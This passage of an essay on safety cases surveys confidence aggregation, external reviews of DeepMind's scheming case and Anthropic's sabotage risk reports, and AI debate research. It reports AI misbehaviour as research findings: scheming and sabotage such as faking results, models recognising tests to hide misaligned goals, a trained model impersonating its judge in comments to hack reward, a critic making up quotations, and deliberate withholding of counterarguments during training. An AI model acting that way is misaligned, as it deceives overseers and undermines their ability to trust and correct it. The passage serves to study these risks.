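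Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier methods had the opposite fault. One multiplied the confidence in all the claims, so twenty claims at 95 per cent each would give 36 per cent for the whole argument, and deleting part of the evidence would raise the figure. They no longer recommend this method for general use.

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby offered a replacement. Assessors ask which concerns each narrower claim removes, and how those concerns overlap, before choosing a formula. The table applies several formulas to three claims that assessors believe with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence:

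| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each is a separate, independent way to remove the same concerns | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | The highest of the three | 90% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | The average | 85% |
| All three must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
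| All three must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |

The same three judgements can therefore give anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent. An assessor who chose the wrong row would make a much larger error than one who misjudged a claim by a few points.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. A very weak claim should fail that judgement, so high confidence in other claims cannot make up for it. They also multiply the result by their confidence that the hazard list is complete. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90 per cent, then 99.9 per cent confidence in the list gives 89.9 per cent overall, and almost no confidence in the list gives nearly zero. This answers the most absurd examples. But the protection depends on the reviewers who judge soundness,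 and they could wrongly pass a claim that deserves only 50 per cent confidence.

Some of the new results are also odd. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. Together they give 99.5 per cent. But if the assessors are only 90 per cent confident that the two are independent enough, the method multiplies 99.5 by 90 per cent and gives about 89.6, which is less than testing gave alone. The testing would still support the claim even if it overlapped completely with the analysis, and allowing for that would give about 99 per cent.

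In another example, three groups of hazards account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and assessors are 90, 95 and 80 per cent confident that the makers have dealt with them. The weighted average, 90.5 per cent, is a sensible estimate of the probability that the system would cope with the next hazard to arise. But the probability that the makers have dealt with all three groups is lower, at only 68 per cent if the three judgements are independent.

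Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. In a model of software testing, for instance, they found that an incorrect program would pass its tests 33 per cent of the time. The weak point was the "oracle", the standard for deciding whether an output is right. The figure fell to 13 per cent when they required a specification that people could readily test. The model's probabilities were "plucked from the air", but the exercise still showed where better evidence would help most.

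They also suggest a calculation that allows for the argument being wrong. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 in a million if an argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong, and assessors are 99 per cent confident in the argument. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

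In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

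*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, whose staff clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone so that the others' opinions would not limit what they looked for.

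The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses. But they could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed possible defeaters but had not estimated the risks they posed or explained why those risks were acceptable. In Assurance 2.0's terms, these were open defeaters rather than residual doubts.

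The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this assumption that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which involved no stealth but crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls below their own threshold. Both incidents show that ordinary oversight sometimes fails to prevent enormous harm, but because they were accidents, they do not show that somebody could have done the same thing on purpose.

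The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original:

- The tests do not justify the claim. They measured behaviour on particular tasks, but DeepMind drew a conclusion about what the model is unable to do, and did not prove that the model had tried its best.
- The reliance on human oversight is unjustified. DeepMind did not specify what that oversight consists of, and the comparison between AI systems and human employees is weak.
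- Tests of a finished product are not enough. A developer also needs to show that its organisation and its development process are sound.

The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in the sense that matters for deployment. They also rated the evidence on situational awareness as moderate for the behaviour tested and weak for deployment. They reported these judgements in words rather than as probabilities because they thought that probabilities would be too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. Two of them tried weighing the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable but the results not directly useful.

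The reviewers found that the argument did not support its conclusion well enough for such a high-stakes decision, but this does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had ever used the argument for such a decision, and it may have been only a research exercise. The review does not measure how well Assurance 2.0 works either, since Bloomfield helped to write it and no second team used another method. Still, six people with limited access found substantial objections to a carefully prepared case.

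### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has worked more closely with a developer, Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

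For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, internal documents and written answers, and let METR interview key employees. It also completed a checklist to confirm assumptions METR expected to rely on. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would reveal misaligned reasoning, but agreed that the risk was very low.

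METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided an unredacted report, along with a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, however, it had two major disagreements with the reasoning. It thought the evidence about the model's goals was weaker than Anthropic claimed, because the model might recognise when people were testing it. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, since the main source was a small survey of employees.

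METR answered "Uncertain" to one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. This is in effect a claim about the detection rate. METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but the less likely the assessment was to reveal such goals, the less this lack of evidence shows. METR also learned that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems. The correction made that result slightly less worrying, but METR became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

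| | DeepMind, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Barrett and colleagues | METR | METR |
| Access | The published case, a clarification and comments on a draft | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers |
| Main disagreement | Test results give weak support to claims about deployment | Possible overconfidence about monitoring | Weak evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities |
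| Conclusion | The case has important gaps | The risk is very low | The risk is very low but not negligible |

The reviews concerned different models and asked different questions, so the bottom row doesn't show that closer contact makes reviewers more lenient. Barrett and colleagues judged whether an argument was good enough to rely on, while METR also said whether it agreed with the conclusion. A reviewer can think that a claim is probably true but that the argument for it is poor, and METR comes close to saying both in its second review.

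METR was more confident in that conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is legitimate evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. It is also better evidence about harm that appears quickly than about sabotage that might contribute to a catastrophe much later.

Closer access also made METR dependent on Anthropic's answers, some of which outsiders cannot read. In a separate pilot project, METR assessed risks across several AI companies without giving them the right to approve publication, but it acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Outsiders can still notice omissions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument about automated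 research overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

### Safe design and clean test results

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that safety cases for advanced AI present a system as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it at deployment. Aircraft makers test how propellers withstand bird strikes, for example, but they argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when they start building the system and maintain it until they retire the system. Developers could then respond to a hazard by changing how they train the model, instead of looking for the hazard in the finished product.

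The survival formula gives them some support, because a careful designer lowers the chance that a system is unsafe before anyone reviews it. If 2 per cent of a careful maker's pumps are unsafe and reviewers catch only 30 per cent of those, an accepted pump has about a 1.6 per cent chance of being unsafe. When 10 per cent of a maker's designs were unsafe, the figure was 2.4 per cent, even though reviewers caught 80 per cent of the unsafe ones.

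The criticism fits some cases better than others. Anthropic argued partly from how it trains its models, and METR agreed that this training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The comparison to aircraft is also imperfect, because an aircraft engineer can usually explain why a part will hold. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find such reasons after the fact for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the structure and design that could supply them. Developers can still record what they did and why, but if the record does not explain why the result is safe, they could not honestly call their justification indefeasible.

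### Whether anybody understands the case

People can also rely on a well-constructed argument without understanding it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that this will become more common as AI tools write more of the documents. People often believe they understand something complicated until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer who reads a fluent and consistent safety case may therefore mistake familiarity for understanding. Bloomfield proposes that safety engineers assess understanding explicitly, as they already assess arguments and evidence.

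In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a procedure with two documents. In an "Understanding Basis", experts explain why their collective understanding is enough for the decision. They include the simplifications in their models and say why these are "true enough" for the purpose. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it.

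Nobody has to understand everything. The head of a hospital may rely on an engineer's proof about a pump's software, but must say so and give grounds for trusting the engineer. They must also list what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on it. A gap is harmless if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they must fill it, find somebody they have good reason to trust, or refrain from deciding. They also record even a vague unease, which becomes a defeater if investigation does not dispel it.

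Barrett and colleagues tried the procedure on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to let an AI system write its product code. They report that it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unclear how well the tests work.

Understanding should at least be easier to check than the absence of credible doubt. An examiner can ask the head of the hospital what would happen if the maker changed the pump's software, and compare the answer with an engineer's. Such questions would probably have exposed the advisers who approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. The questions would help less when the experts share a mistake. The planners at Bikini could presumably have explained their model of the cloud and predicted what it implied for a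 larger bomb, but the model would still have been wrong.

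## Debates designed so that the true side wins

Experts who fully understand a safety case can still share a mistake, which their review will miss. AI researchers have tried to design debates in which telling the truth is the best way to win. If they succeeded, people could infer that a winning claim is true, even when the debaters know far more than the judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems by having them play it many times. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

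### How a debate narrows to one checkable step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the proponent says there are seven primes below 16, but there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check them all.

1. The proponent has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. It says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second half really contains only two, so the challenger points to it.
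2. The proponent splits that half, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The challenger points to 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13.
3. The proponent claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. The challenger points to 14 and 15.
4. The proponent has to name the prime, and says 15. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and the challenger wins.

The totals for the two halves must add up to the total for the whole range, so if that total is false, the total for at least one half is false too. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the first billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds. If the proponent had given the correct total, six, it could have answered truthfully every time and won.

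Irving and colleagues prove that a judge watching two debaters who play perfectly can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. The same judge, checking a single system's answer, can settle only questions whose answers have reasonably short proofs (the class NP). The debater defending the true answer has a winning strategy, as the proponent of a valid thesis does in dialogical logic, but here the debate can end with a check of fact.

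The result depends on three assumptions:

- Both sides play optimally. Irving and colleagues place no limit on the debaters' computing power.
- The judge decides the final step correctly.
- The challenger can find the flaw. In the example, it has to know the true number of primes in every range.

The debaters also need something they cannot lie about. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. They tried the game on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The program saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. A debater could pick a misleading pixel but could not change its colour.

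### When neither side can find the error

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as saying something ambiguous and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for this tactic in AI debaters was to let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know what had been said since.

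Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a more convincing one for every physics question they studied.

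Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. The challenger has to guess which step is wrong, so the chance of finding the error is 0.1 per cent. Even if true arguments always survive this check, surviving it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.001. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 950 steps, so there would be little point in holding a debate.

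The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. An expert who has seen many examples may rightly be 90 per cent confident of something but unable to give reasons that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters had the resources to verify.

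### Giving the challenger an easier job

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the challenger find the error. The proponent, called the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the challenger, called the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. At each stage, the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with what its probabilities for the parts imply or, in the last round, with a human judgement. The prover scores by predicting the direction of a discrepancy, and scores more if the discrepancy is large.

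Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can consistently say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90 per cent likely to be true. The part the prover picks will probably be true, leaving the estimator only 10 percentage points out. If the prover hides the error among ten parts again in the next round, the estimator will probably be only about one point out. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

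Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts have only a small effect on the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

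They give the example of a drug that worked in two-thirds of its studies. The claim that most studies favour the drug would fail only if a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4. Safety claims are often less stable. If a pump is safe only when its makers have dealt with all eight hazards, a 1 per cent chance of error about each hazard could add up to 8 per cent for the whole claim, so ρ is 8. With a hundred hazards, ρ would be 100.

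The theorem guarantees an honest prover a score of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With three splits, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/4,096 when ρ is 8. At the lower score, developers would need many more debates before training noticeably rewarded honesty. If an argument is too unstable, the prover loses even if its conclusion is true. This error is safer than accepting a false conclusion, but it could mean rejecting many sound safety cases.

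The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so winning one debate does not prove that the winner was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing it uses the true answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces one.

In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a corrected version of the theorem. The earlier proof contained an error because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

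### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Most of the early experiments used short stories that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Short debates did not help judges in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

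Some of the comparisons were also unfair to consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. In one experiment described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed this adviser about 90 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters still made the judge more accurate in a later experiment with a better calibrated judge.

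More recent experiments let the judge see the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, a copy of it criticise the solutions, and a weaker model judge whether they were correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

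Debate may do more good during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell as it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there much longer. Training on the real answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic.

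The critic learned to fool the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. It behaved better with a limit, but it still made up quotations from the solution when the judge was weakened.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, as well as AI judges, on little-known facts about science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The table gives some of the results, including two for AI judges without any such belief:

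| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

(The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.)

Debate clearly helped people, though those who read a debate started with more mistakes to correct than those who questioned an adviser. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not very high, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The odds that a person chooses the right side are about 1.4 to 1, which is 1.3 decibans of evidence, compared with 2.7 from the weighted vote.

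Style can also change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing that it kept returning to. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

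Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Their imaginary system does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

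- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- This share stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the system through debate.
- The system cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The last claim depends on arithmetic as well as security. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions before the developer resets it, and 0.1 per cent of them, or about ten, are bad. The company is probably safe if serious sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a small number of errors could not be disastrous.

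The second claim is harder to support. Debate is for questions that people can't answer themselves, so the developer cannot compare the system's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare them with the answers of an ideal process that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and apply human judgement to each branch. They hypothesise that this process, which would be infeasible to run, would give mostly true answers. In effect, the safety case replaces truth with survival in a complete discussion. That is a much harder test than satisfying a few reviewers, but a false claim could still pass it if people share a bias or if a word changes meaning unnoticed between branches.

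The first claim also has a gap, because a system might deliberately avoid certain good counterarguments during training so that its developers never learn of them or reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to rule this out, and conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

Feakins and colleagues object that developers try to justify AI systems only after building them. That objection applies less to this sketch than to most, since the sketch relies mainly on how the developer trains the system.

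### Debating whether an unknown flaw exists

Debate is well suited to showing that a suspected flaw is real. If a challenger suggests that an insulin pump repeats a dose when the clocks change, the judge can turn back the pump's clock and count the doses. Debate is much less suited to showing that there are no other flaws.

The debate about primes worked because the two halves of a range contain every number in it. A pump's maker could likewise cover every possible failure by dividing them into software, hardware, misuse and everything else. The debaters may be able to trace the first three to something checkable, such as a line of code. But they can't do this with "everything else", which contains the unconceived alternatives.

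In a prover-estimator debate, the estimator could assign a probability to that category of flaw, perhaps 5 per cent. But an honest prover would not know the right answer, so the theorem no longer guarantees that it can win. The judge also has nothing to compare the 5 per cent with. If the judge never recognises such flaws, training will reward the estimator for answering 0.1 per cent instead, however common the flaws are.

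The challenger may also have the same blind spots as the proponent. Kenton and colleagues had a single model play both roles, and Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. Using models from different developers might help, though models trained on similar data may overlook similar things.

It would be hard to find out how well the debates were working. In each of these recent experiments, the researchers could count the judge's mistakes because they knew the right answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, but nobody can check this for unknown flaws. Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits carry over to subjects where no one can verify the answers.

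Experimenters could test debate on products that passed review and later turned out to be dangerous. They would give the debaters the original safety case and count how often a debate exposed the fault, using only faults discovered after the models' training data ended. They would also need safe products for comparison, since a challenger that objects to everything would expose every fault. This would measure how well debate finds flaws that human reviewers missed, but only those that people have since discovered.

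## Acting on an accepted claim when failure would be catastrophic and irreversible

Regulators can't wait for a reliable way to detect unknown flaws before deciding whether patients may use a pump, because patients also suffer if they go without a good one. The strength of the safety evidence regulators need therefore depends on what people would gain from a safe system and lose from an unsafe one.

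### The threshold for action

Let *G* be the gain from deploying a safe system and *L* the loss from deploying an unsafe one, both compared with not deploying it. If the system has a probability *q* of being unsafe, the expected value of deploying it is

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

The value of not deploying it is zero, so deployment is worthwhile on average only if

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a hospital judges that an unsafe pump would do 20 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. It should then accept a pump only if the chance that the pump is unsafe is below 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. A pump that passes a review that catches 80 per cent of unsafe designs has a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsafe, the figure given earlier, so the hospital should accept it. If the harm would be 100 times the good, the threshold is just under 1 per cent, and the hospital should reject the same pump after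 the same review.

If *L* is a million times *G*, the threshold is about one in a million. For review alone to reduce a 10 per cent chance of danger to that level, the reviewers would have to miss fewer than about nine in every million unsafe systems, even if they never rejected a sound case. The medical reviewers who looked for planted errors missed about two-thirds of the major ones.

Many reviews would help only to a limited extent. Raising the odds of safety from 9 to 1 to a million to 1 means multiplying them by about 111,000, and passing a review that catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe ones multiplies them by 4.5. Eight such reviews would be enough if they were independent, but a safe system would have only a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight. And if one in 1,000 unsafe systems had a flaw that nobody could conceive of, a system that passed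 would still have about a one in 9,000 chance of being unsafe, even if reviewers caught every other flaw.

If careful design had already reduced the chance that a system is unsafe to one in 100,000, reviewers would need to catch only about 90 per cent of unsafe systems to bring it down to one in a million. But somebody has to argue that the chance is one in 100,000, and that argument could be wrong.

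### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Assurance 2.0 includes a calculation that allows for the argument being wrong, which is one use of a more general formula. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument's being sound, and give the full probability of the disaster as

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

When experts report that the risk of disaster is one in a billion, their figure is only P(*X*|*A*), the risk if their argument is sound. Suppose their argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the experts' figure.

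A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. Hospital staff, who know that lives are at stake, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Experts can also calculate correctly from a bad model or theory. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was much too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it.

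Small chances of error add up in a long argument. The calculation that put the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below two in a billion per year took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated upper limit on the annual risk.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, before it started running. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. With 6.5 billion people alive, a probability *q* of that outcome is at least as bad as the certain loss of 6.5 billion × *q* lives. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, *q* has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. The threshold for action is the same when *G* is 1,000 lives and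 *L* is 6.5 billion.

They then granted, for the sake of argument, that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Even so, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They could find no good reason to be that confident, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

That 0.15 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation, as they acknowledge, because hardly anyone knows what figure to use instead. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had, however, offered three arguments that the collider was safe. First, several theories imply that small black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done the damage people feared from the collider. Third, if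 both claims were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the arguments share some physics, so they are unlikely to be fully independent.

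One objection to the method is that a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is right for moderate risks, but an estimate of one in a billion could be too low by far more than it could be too high. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for the pencil, but with a new machine somebody has to judge whether a feared mechanism is plausible enough that the risks no longer cancel out, and experts can get that judgement wrong too.

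The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take experts' figures at face value. The estimate in the first example then becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still 100 times what the experts reported. The method still allows people to know some very small probabilities. Lottery operators, for example, routinely calculate them using a model that they have every reason to trust.

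### Who should set the standard of evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician Clifford tells of a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He has doubts, but talks himself out of them by recalling how many voyages the ship has survived. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he came to believe it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The people who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying reasoned much like the shipowner.

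Somebody might object that the shipowner was wrong to send the ship, not to believe it was safe. Clifford agrees that even a man certain of his ship should have it examined before trusting other people's lives to it. But he adds that a man who already believes strongly can't examine the evidence as fairly as one who is in doubt. This bias is a reason for someone other than the maker to review a safety case, but it doesn't settle how much evidence the reviewers should demand.

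Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how sure scientists must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. They never completely verify a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. They should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question. On this view, people who accept a safety claim are making a moral judgement about *G* and *L* in the formula, whether they notice it or not.

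The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He considers a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. If a scientist announces that the batch is safe, or that it isn't, the announcement will be wrong for one of them whenever the probability falls between their two thresholds. The scientist should instead report the probability and let each of them decide.

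A safety case partly avoids this problem because its claim covers only a stated use and setting. Reviewers can accept a pump for adults in hospital and reject it for small children at home, and Jeffrey allows for such separate decisions. But hospitals may still differ in how much they would gain from a pump, for example because one already has a good alternative, and they can't account for this if all they have is a verdict of "accepted". They would learn more if they also had the panel's estimate of the remaining danger.

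Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 98 per cent, and so has still had to decide that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, one being that it bears no resemblance to ordinary science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving the probability that they are true.

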